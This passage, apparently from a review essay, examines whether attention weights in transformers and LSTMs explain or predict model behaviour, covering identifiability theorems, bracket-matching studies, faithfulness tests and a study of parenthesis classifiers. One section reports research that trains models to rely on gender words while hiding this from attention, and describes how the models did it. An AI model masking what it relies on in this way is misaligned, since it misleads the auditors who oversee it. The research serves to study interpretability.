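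In such a network, a score matrix M assigns the score xᵀMy to a pair of positions with vectors x and y. Konda proved that the input-output function determines the score matrix of every layer, and therefore the attention weights on every input. The exceptions are so rare that randomly chosen parameters would have zero probability of being one. (The separate query and key matrices remain ambiguous, because only their product affects the scores.)

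The proof uses inputs whose token vectors differ only by a small amount ε. The first layer shifts the average of the vectors by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks the differences between them to the order of ε³. The second layer then shifts the average by about ε⁶, and the third by about ε¹⁸. Because these shifts differ so much in size, one can work out the first layer, subtract its effect, and move on to the next.

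The same shrinking makes the later layers very hard to recover in practice. When ε is 0.1, the third layer's contribution is on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. In one of Konda's simulations, the only unknown parameter was estimated from one noisy output. The typical error was 0.5% when the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, but 131% when the noise was a thousand times larger. In some cases, recovery is impossible even without noise. If a layer's score matrix is zero, the layer attends uniformly and gives every position the same vector, so the score matrices of later layers have no effect.

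Layers with several heads are ambiguous in another way. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, point out that if heads share a score matrix, the output depends only on the sum of their value vectors, and many sets of value vectors have the same sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that a single layer has a unique description after one merges such heads and drops any whose values cancel. Two heads that cancel each other could share any attention pattern without affecting the output.

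In Konda's networks, two models that differ in attention nearly always behave differently on some input. The difference in behaviour may be too small to measure or occur only on inputs of no interest. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for full transformers.

### Matching brackets with uniform attention

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The strings have several types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth. After "([]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")", because the round bracket is the last one still open. One might therefore expect a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, a pattern Wen and colleagues call stack-like, after the data structure that programs use to keep track of open brackets.

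Their main theorem is about two-layer transformers with what they call a minimal first layer. The first layer's output at each position depends only on the type of the bracket there and its depth, the number of brackets open at that point. The second layer has to work out which bracket is still open. Let s(q, x) be the score that the second layer gives to bracket x when the attending position holds bracket q. The balance condition is that, for every matching pair of brackets,

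s(q, open) − s(q, close) = s(q′, open) − s(q′, close)

where q and q′ are any closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. Softmax turns a fixed difference between scores into a fixed ratio between attention weights. Suppose an opening bracket always receives three times the weight of its partner, say 0.3 and 0.1. The network can then give them values of 1 and −3, so that their contributions cancel (0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0) and only unmatched brackets affect the output.

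Wen and colleagues proved that a network of this kind must satisfy the balance condition if it predicts optimally at every length and every bracket contributes something to the attention output. If a matched pair left any remainder, inserting more and more copies of that pair into a string would make the remainders add up until they outweighed everything else. Because the layer rescales its attention output to a fixed length, the trace of the last open bracket would then shrink towards zero, and the network could no longer predict which closing bracket comes next. Wen and colleagues also constructed networks that satisfy the condition and predict optimally, using a large enough feed-forward network to process the result.

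A second theorem covers networks that are nearly, rather than perfectly, optimal on strings of length N. In these networks, the remainder from a matched pair can be at most a constant divided by N, relative to the signal that the network uses to distinguish prefixes. The definition of "nearly optimal" is extremely strict because it has to guarantee accurate predictions on even the rarest prefix. With two types of bracket, a maximum depth of four and even odds of opening or closing, the theorem first applies at length 33 and requires a loss below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, some of which were only about 97% accurate, had far higher losses.

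Many attention patterns satisfy the balance condition, including uniform attention, because all its scores are equal. In the construction by Wen and colleagues, the first layer averages over all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. Comparing this average with the contribution of a special starting token gives the depth. In the second layer, matched pairs cancel, leaving a sum with a separate direction for each type and depth of open bracket. The feed-forward network picks out the deepest one. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

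Uniform attention is also enough for the simpler task that Li and colleagues gave their classifiers, judging strings with one type of bracket. The first layer can compute a running count of opening minus closing brackets, and its feed-forward network can flag every position where the count is negative. The second layer averages the flags, and any average above zero means the string is badly nested. For "())(", the counts are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the average is 1/4. A model can therefore follow the nesting rule without any head attending differently to the positions that break it.

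The guarantee for strings of any length depends on rescaling the attention output before adding the layer's input to it, as Wen and colleagues do. The more standard design that they compare with theirs rescales after the addition. In that design, as the string grows, the few unmatched brackets make up an ever smaller part of the average, while the layer's input stays the same size and obscures their contribution.

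### Attention in the trained bracket models

Wen and colleagues trained models to test whether training might still favour the stack-like pattern. Most had two layers with one head each and learned from strings shorter than 28 brackets. All of them chose the correct final closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention was usually not stack-like, and it varied with the random seed, learning rate and position encoding.

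Wen and colleagues measured the variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same prefix, then averaging over models from 40 random initialisations. On one prefix, the average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Models with a minimal first layer differed by only 0.24, so the architecture strongly affects how much attention varies between initialisations.

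Each model's attention can be non-random even when the score is near the random baseline. In a further experiment with a baseline of 3.33, second-layer attention differed by 5.1 to 9.3, depending on the task and the number of layers, and third-layer attention by about 24 to 26. Differences can exceed the baseline because random patterns spread their weight thinly and so resemble one another, whereas trained heads can concentrate it in different places. On some prefixes, for instance, some models attended mainly to the current position and others mainly to the start.

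This variety is discouraging for someone trying to interpret a single head. Predicting behaviour from attention patterns requires such variety, but it helps only if it is related to behaviour, and Wen and colleagues found mixed evidence that it is. They used the attention scores and value vectors to measure how far models with a minimal first layer departed from the balance condition. They then tested the models on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Larger departures correlated with lower accuracy among models trained on complete strings, but not among those trained on strings that could stop before every bracket had closed.

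Wen and colleagues also penalized models during training for changing their predictions when a balanced group of brackets was placed in front of the string. The penalty reduced the departures from balance and improved accuracy on long strings in both cases. But it is part of the training configuration, so a forecaster who knew about it could have expected the improvement without measuring balance.

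### From possible models to trained ones

The uniform-attention constructions prove that no particular attention pattern is necessary to solve these tasks. A detector that relies on one pattern will therefore miss any model that solves the task without it, as Li and colleagues found with some of their classifiers. Because of these misses, if 40% of rule-following models lack the pattern, a detector that reports only whether the pattern is present cannot have an AUROC above 0.80, even if it has no false alarms.

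Attention patterns can also suggest behaviour that a model doesn't have. Wen and colleagues note that setting a model's output layer to zero makes its output constant, whatever its query and key matrices are, so attention alone never guarantees a behaviour. They also trained a one-layer model to copy its input. Its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying, but the model could copy through its skip connections.

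Attention patterns can still help predict behaviour despite these theorems. The theorems establish that certain models exist, but not how often training produces them, so they do not show that pattern and behaviour are unrelated among models with the same settings. Suppose that 50 of 100 models with the same settings follow a rule, and that a pattern appears in 30 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. The pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for following the rule, but the chance that a model follows it is 86% when the pattern is present and 31% when it is absent. Checking for the pattern therefore provides about 0.21 bits of information about whether a model follows the rule, beyond what the settings provide.

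Training can also reach far fewer solutions than are possible. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more influential than others. Different groupings can describe the same sequences, so many arrangements of attention would work. In the main experiments, training consistently led to the same arrangement, with each head attending to its own group. All the heads first attended to the most influential group, then moved to the rest one after another. When the groups overlapped, the initial parameters could influence which arrangement emerged.

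The attention of these models also matched what they had learned. With only 600 training sequences, a model attended mainly to the two most influential groups and gave little weight to the third. When training sets were small, the predictions came close to those of models that had no access to the less influential positions. Attention and behaviour are clearly related here, but the amount of training data drives both, and a forecaster would already know that amount.

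Li and colleagues' classifiers are a more useful case because models with identical settings could learn different rules. Uniform attention would have been enough for the nesting rule here too, but classifiers were more likely to follow it if their attention separated the positions that broke the rule from the rest.

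## Experiments that alter attention in a single model

In 2019, several research groups began testing attention-based explanations by changing a trained model's attention and observing its answers. Theorems show that other weights could give the same output, while these experiments measured how much the weights matter in trained models. Most were small recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, and a few were early transformers. Researchers have since applied similar tests to large language models, with better controls. Nearly all of this work is about faithfulness, so its bearing on prediction has to be worked out separately for each design.

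### Comparing, shuffling and replacing weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions, keeping a running memory, so the vector for each word also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence implies another.

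Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. For each text, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the attention weights and each of two such measures. The first was the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out importance, which is the change in output when the word is deleted.

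Attention's average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class, and its average correlation with leave-one-out importance ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Many of these correlations were near 0.4, which means that the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The gradient and leave-one-out importance generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

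Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their ranking by importance is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept that this may lower the correlations, and that attention might agree better with the other measures on the few most important words. But noise alone would not explain why attention correlated much more strongly with the gradient when they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, with average correlations between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the LSTM is the problem, because a large attention weight on one position may reflect information from other words.

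In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a model's attention weights would change its predictions. For each text, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times. Many predictions barely changed, even when the original attention had focused on one word. In one film review, the model's attention focused on "waste", and it gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006.

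An LSTM could produce this result by mixing information across positions. If the three positions in "film was dull" had values of −1.8, −1.7 and −1.75, instead of 1, 0 and −3, any attention weights would give an output between −1.8 and −1.7.

Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the model's own attention weights while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no positions. The difference was often close to that maximum. In the film review, the search moved the focus from "waste" to "was" without affecting the prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Changing the attention did affect those predictions, probably because a few words in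 the summary revealed the diagnosis.

These results are good evidence against reading an LSTM's attention heatmap as a list of the words that caused its answer. They provide little evidence about whether attention predicts behaviour, because the model computes its attention from the same vectors that determine its answer. Attention and the answer can therefore vary together even if overriding the attention has no effect. The adversarial weights are even less relevant to prediction, since anyone predicting the model's behaviour would use the weights it actually computes.

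### How many weights it takes to change a decision

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. This test is easier because it ignores how earlier layers mixed the words. They trained 24 classifiers to sort reviews and questions into five or ten categories. Some classifiers attended to words and others to whole sentences. Before the attention layer, each classifier had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that combines only neighbouring words, or no encoder.

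Serrano and Smith set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the largest weight changed between 9.2% and 14.4% of decisions, depending on the dataset. Removing a different weight, chosen at random, changed between 1.8% and 5.4%. Attention therefore carries some information about importance, but at least 85% of decisions did not change when the most attended sentence was removed, even though the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. This may be partly because the text is redundant, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

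They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with three others: a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight.

Attention often needed fewer removals than the random ranking but did worse than the gradient. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. In some cases, the model kept its decision until nearly every item had been removed. Attention was better at identifying a single item, however. Removing its top-ranked item changed the decision more often than removing the gradient's in 14 of the 24 models. Removing the product's top-ranked item changed the decision more often than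 removing attention's in all 24.

Attention was also more informative in models without an encoder, where it ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. On film reviews, for example, removing the most attended sentence changed 41.4% of decisions without an encoder and 14.4% with a recurrent encoder. What a large attention weight means therefore depends on the architecture, which a forecaster already knows.

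Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important the parts of an input are to a model. Here, importance means the effect of an intervention on a decision the model has already made. They didn't test whether attention could help someone anticipate the decisions of an unaltered model.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but disputed their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. The average film review in their data had 179 words, and the new weights had to preserve only one number, the predicted probability, so the search for them was almost bound to succeed. This is much the same reason that attention weights are not identifiable.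 Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide an explanation of a prediction without it being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using LSTMs and the binary classification tasks. The first compared learned attention with a uniform-attention baseline. If the baseline works as well, the task is a poor place to study what learned attention explains. The paper measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Uniform attention lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two sets of news articles, so the paper excluded both. It kept SST, a set of short film reviews, as a borderline case. The largest drop was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

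Next, they measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. They trained eight models with the same settings but different random seeds and compared their attention with the original model's. Attention on SST was surprisingly stable across seeds. For patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone altered attention so much that the large difference between the original weights and Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights seemed less remarkable.

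The eight models differed only in their seeds, so this comparison is an early test of what attention reveals beyond the training settings. On SST, attention varied too little between runs to add much information to the settings. For patients without diabetes, it varied more and could have added something if the variation correlated with differences in behaviour.

Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how far each run's attention and predictions departed from the original model's, but they used these distances as a benchmark for the adversarial models and did not test whether the two were connected. Eight runs would have been too few to establish a connection. Their test texts also resembled the training texts, and models with different seeds tend to differ most on inputs unlike their training data.

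In their third test, they trained a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, then averages the results using frozen attention weights supplied from outside. If an LSTM's attention weights help this model, they must contain information that is useful outside the LSTM. The LSTM's weights worked better than uniform weights on all four remaining datasets, and better than weights the simple model learned itself.

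For the fourth test, they trained adversaries as whole models, so that one set of parameters had to produce the misleading attention for every text. For an original model b and an adversary a, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ∥ α_b)

The first term is the total variation distance between the two models' predicted probabilities. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the adversary's attention weights αₐ move away from the original weights α_b. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different.

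With mild settings of λ, the adversaries' F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original models', but their attention diverged by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. The table shows results for a stronger setting, where the divergence was 0.58 to 0.65.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
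| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The IMDb results partly support Jain and Wallace. The adversary's attention was almost as different from the original as possible, yet its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should take such cases seriously. But for the same divergence in attention, predictions changed more with their adversaries than with the weights Jain and Wallace chose separately for each input, so the earlier experiment had exaggerated how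 easily attention can be manipulated.

The adversaries' weights also worked poorly in the simple model, except on the anaemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain meaningful information about which words matter. The evidence is strong for diabetes, where the LSTM's weights raised the simple model's F1 from 0.404 to 0.753, but weak for SST, where the improvement was 0.012. Some of the benefit may come from context, because the LSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights.

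Of the four tests, the frozen-weights diagnostic comes closest to measuring prediction, since it scores forecasts on new texts. However, it forecasts the correct label, not the LSTM's own answer, and the model that supplies the weights has the same settings for every text. The adversaries show that attention can change greatly while behaviour on familiar texts stays the same. But they were trained with an unusual objective, which is part of the training configuration, so a forecaster who knew the configuration would have advance warning.

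### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. In one task, the model used biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender was a useful clue. They wanted the model to keep using words such as "she" and "Mr." without this showing in the attention weights.

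They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here, a is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is 0.69λ when a is 0.5 and 0.01λ when a is 0.01.

In an LSTM, the penalty reduced attention on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. An LSTM trained without the gender words reached 93.3%, so the penalised model was evidently still using them. The contrast was clearer when BERT had to identify a person's gender from a biography. It got 99.9% right even though every attention head gave the pronouns less than 0.001% of its attention on average, compared with 72.8% without the pronouns. On film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, however, the penalty reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

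Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models avoided the penalty. An LSTM can copy information about a pronoun into the vectors of neighbouring words. It still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time when the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training. A model without an encoder cannot copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. Multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vectors should reveal the effect of longer vectors, but not the copying.

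The workarounds also varied with the random seed. Some models trained to copy or rearrange sequences attended one or two positions away from the relevant token, while others put all their attention on the first position. As with the trained bracket models, runs with the same settings could do the same task with very different attention patterns.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had influenced 66% of an ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on gender. The study was tiny, but the students' judgements were almost unanimous.

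These experiments show that a model can rely on a word while giving it little attention. They don't show that ordinary training produces such deceptive attention, because the researchers used the penalty to create it deliberately. Pruthi and colleagues point out that any insight from attention depends on knowing the training objective. A forecaster therefore can't treat attention and the training configuration as separate sources of evidence. Little attention on gender words may help predict the behaviour of a normally trained model but not of one trained with the penalty. An auditor who doesn't know about the penalty could make worse predictions with the attention patterns than without them.

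### Supporting and opposing inputs

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports the model's answer or counts against it. In the original "film was dull" example, "film" has a weight of 0.245 and a value of 1. Removing it and rescaling the other weights moves the output from −1.75 to −2.64. The verdict becomes more negative, which means "film" counted against it, although a heatmap of the weights would show the word as a contributor.

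Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this problem affects the word or image region with the largest weight. They removed that input and recorded a violation if the model became more confident in its original answer. They averaged the results over three removal methods, because any single method can create unnatural inputs.

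In recurrent, convolutional and similar models with simple attention layers, the violation rate was 30.9% for attention and 42.5% for randomly chosen inputs. In two early transformers that answered questions about images, the rates were 45.4% and 46.8%, so the last-layer attention that Liu and colleagues tested was barely better than random choice at finding an input that supported the answer. It was still somewhat correlated with the size of an input's effect, with a rank correlation of 0.36 compared with zero for random scores.

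Multiplying attention by its gradient adds the missing sign, which reduced violations to 6.9% in the simpler models. In the transformers, the best method of this kind combined information from all layers and reduced violations to 21.2%. Liu and colleagues found more violations as they added layers to the simpler models, so results from shallow networks may understate violations in deep ones.

The lack of a sign is a serious defect in an explanation of a single decision. It matters less for prediction, because a predictor can learn the direction from earlier cases. If strong attention to "not" has usually accompanied negative verdicts, the predictor can use that pattern even if we can't tell which way "not" pushed the output in any one case. This works only if the relationship holds in new cases, which the violation test doesn't check.

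### Tests on large language models

A test that removes words from a prompt measures both how important the words were and how much their removal damaged the text. To separate the two, recent studies try to compare competing explanations using removals that damage the text equally.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a test that uses each word's importance score as the probability of keeping it. The test keeps more words when an explanation's scores are higher, so that explanation may look better for that reason alone. Attention weights would be at a particular disadvantage if used directly, because they sum to one and the test would therefore keep only one word on average, however long the prompt.

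Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. To keep half the words in "film was dull", α is about 0.57, and the weights 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 give the words probabilities of about 0.45, 0.26 and 0.79 of being kept. With this correction, they compared last-layer attention, several gradient methods and random scores in versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed the highlighted words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept those words and removed others.

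Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used a simpler control. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the attention-based set beats, so 50% is expected by chance. The table gives attention's win rates for seven language models when the other tokens were deleted. The tasks are judging short and long film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), deciding whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News).

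| Task | DeepSeek | GPT-2 | LFM2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 68.4 |
| IMDB | 84.6 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 52.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 94.9 |
| e-SNLI | 63.7 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| AG News | 49.4 | 70.8 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 | 51.7 | 62.2 |

Attention beat chance in 24 of the 28 combinations, with an average win rate of 64%, compared with 55% for a gradient method. This is a better result for attention than the experiments on recurrent models might suggest, but many of the win rates are only slightly above 50%.

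The win rates also depend heavily on how the unimportant tokens are removed. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the tests but replaced those tokens with text from other examples, which keeps the prompt at a natural length. Llama 3.2's win rate on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while on IMDB it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Qwen's win rate on e-SNLI hardly changed (77.3% and 77.5%), so the evidence for faithful attention is much stronger in that case. Prompt wording also mattered. GPT-2's win rate on SST-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the instructions.

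On e-SNLI, people marked the words that they thought justified each answer. In the three models that Basu and Chakraborty checked, agreement with these choices had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value), so an explanation's plausibility did not predict its faithfulness.

Averaging over every layer and head probably hides much of the variation between heads. A model may have a few heads, such as induction heads, whose attention closely tracks what the model is doing, among hundreds that have other functions. A low win rate for the average is weak evidence about those few heads, the ones a forecaster would most want to examine.

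The random-token control makes these tests far more informative about faithfulness than the earlier ones. It shows whether the highlighted tokens preserve the model's existing answer better than other tokens do, but it does not compare attention with training configuration as a predictor of behaviour. The seven models differ in architecture, size and training data, and there is only one run of each, so differences between their win rates could come entirely from their training configurations. The study also did not test whether models with more faithful attention behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

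## Parenthesis classifiers trained with varied settings

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, with several runs of each training configuration, on a task where two rules fit every training example. They tried to use each model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it had learned.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Every input is a string of up to 40 parentheses, and the model either accepts or rejects it. Both rules depend on the nesting depth at each position j, which is the number of opening symbols so far minus the number of closing ones:

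d(j) = o(j) − c(j)

Under the counting rule, a model accepts a string of n symbols if it has as many opening symbols as closing ones, so that d(n) = 0. The nesting rule also requires d(j) ≥ 0 at every position, because a negative depth means that a closing symbol has no earlier opening symbol to match. The string "()(())" has depths of 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and satisfies both rules. The string "())()(" has depths of 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0. The counting rule accepts it because the final depth is 0, but the nesting rule rejects it because the depth is negative at the third and fifth positions.

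| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
|(()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| (())) | Reject | Reject | Training |
| (()() | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)()( | Accept | Reject | Test only |

Each model saw the same 200,000 distinct training strings five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify them all correctly by following either rule. To find out which rule each model had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects all of these strings, while one that follows the counting rule accepts them all.

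In the study, a model's out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of these strings that it rejects. "Rejection rate" is a plainer name, since the training data doesn't rule out either answer.

### What the settings decide

Li and colleagues trained models with every combination of one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 configurations, they trained 15 models, combining five sets of initial parameters with three orders of the training data. The heads in a layer divide a fixed number of parameters between them, so using four heads instead of two does not make a model larger. All 270 models classified at least 99% of new in-distribution strings correctly.

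*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024; "OOD" means out-of-distribution) had already used a population of this size to study how settings and seeds affect the rule a model learns. It found that models with different numbers of layers tend to learn different rules. The table shows how many models in the 2025 study came close to each rule.

| Layers | Models | Reject none of the test strings | Reject at least 90% |
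|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| Two | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Most two-layer models tend to classify strings by nesting. Their rejection rates cluster around 90%, and only 2% reject fewer than 20% of the test strings. Three-layer models vary much more. Twenty reject fewer than 10% of the strings, 13 reject at least 90%, and the other 57 fall in between.

Weight decay makes models with the same number of layers behave more alike, but the rule it favours depends on the number of layers. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay follow the counting rule. Weight decay also favours counting in three-layer models, but it favours nesting in two-layer models, all of which are on the nesting side at the highest weight decay. The number of heads per layer had no statistically significant effect at any depth.

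Twelve one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, follow neither rule on the test strings. They accept a string if its first symbol is an opening parenthesis and reject it otherwise, so they reject the roughly 55% of test strings that begin with a closing parenthesis. They can't be relying on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the strings they should reject and limit accuracy to about 75%. Accuracy on familiar strings therefore doesn't reveal the shortcut. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they saw in training.

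Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same task, and every one that mastered the familiar strings rejected more than 60% of the test strings. Knowing a model's architecture would therefore be enough to predict that an LSTM would lean towards nesting.

Chance still has a large effect on the transformers. With the settings fixed, changing only the order of the training data or only the initial parameters often moved the rejection rate by ten percentage points or more. The largest differences exceeded 90 points, so two models trained with the same settings can follow opposite rules.

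Only 53% of the transformers settled on a rule, although all of them had mastered the familiar strings. Li and colleagues counted a model as settled if its rejection rate stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all the rest of training. Models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had learned to classify the training data. Only three of the 270 models rejected every test string, so for many of the others, "follows the nesting rule" is shorthand for rejecting most of the strings that break it.

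### Heads that track nesting depth

The models give their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues looked at how each head distributes its attention from that marker across the symbols in the string. The table shows two invented heads processing "())()(". The rest of each head's attention goes to the markers at the start and end of the string.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
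|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Head A's attention | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Head B's attention | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Head A gives both positions with negative depth more attention than any other. By the study's definition, a head favours negative depth on a string if there is a threshold t > 0 such that the attention weight is at least t at every position with negative depth and below t at every other position. For Head A, 0.12 is such a threshold. Head B favours non-negative depth, because its weights are at least 0.12 at the positions with non-negative depth and below 0.12 at the rest. If Head A gave position 5 a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.15, no threshold would separate the positions and the head would favour neither.

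This condition is unlikely to be met by chance. If six attention weights were randomly ordered, the two largest would fall on the two positions at negative depth once in 15 strings. With 20 symbols, eight of them at negative depth, the equivalent match would occur about once in 126,000 strings.

A head counts as hierarchical if it favours one side or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. The model should reject every familiar string of this kind, since a properly nested string never has a negative depth. Investigators can therefore classify a head without showing the model any string on which the two rules disagree.

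Li and colleagues describe two main types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head favours positions with negative depth on at least 80% of these mixed strings. A sign-matching head favours positions whose depth has the same sign as the string's final depth, with zero counting as positive. In "())", where the depths are 1, 0 and −1, a sign-matching head favours the third position. In ")((", where the depths are −1, 0 and 1, it favours the second and third.

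Of the 91 models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 74 have sign-matching heads only, eight have violation-detecting heads only, and seven have both. The remaining two have a hierarchical head that fits neither description.

The most common type of head is also the less intuitive indicator of nesting. Every test string ends at depth zero, so a head that still matches signs there attends to the positions that do not break the rule. Ablation suggests that these heads hinder nesting, even though models with them are more likely to nest.

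Heads can also behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar strings. On the test strings, 23% of the hierarchical heads no longer met the definition, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation detectors. A head's type on familiar strings is therefore evidence about which rule the model learned, but it doesn't reliably predict what the head will do on unfamiliar ones.

No one-layer model has a hierarchical head, and none of the deeper models has one in its first layer. A first-layer head scores each position using only its symbol and its place in the string, but nesting depth also depends on all the symbols before it. For example, the "(" in fourth place has a depth of 2 in "()((" and −2 in ")))(", yet a first-layer head gives it the same score in both. A head can track depth only if an earlier layer has combined information from the preceding symbols. A forecaster who knows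 that a model has only one layer therefore learns nothing more from the absence of a hierarchical head.

### How well the heads identify nesting

A revised version of the study uses the heads as a simple detector, which predicts nesting if a model has at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings and counting if it has none. A model is labelled as nesting if it rejects more than half of the test strings. The detector's scores cover only the 180 models with two or three layers. Excluding the one-layer models avoids mislabelling the 12 models that classify strings by their first symbol, which reject about 55% of the test strings and would be labelled as nesting.

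The detector has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68, meaning that 96% of the models it flags nest and that it flags 68% of the models that nest. Given that 91 models have a hierarchical head, these rates imply the following counts.

| Hierarchical head | Nesting | Counting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87 | 4 | 91 |
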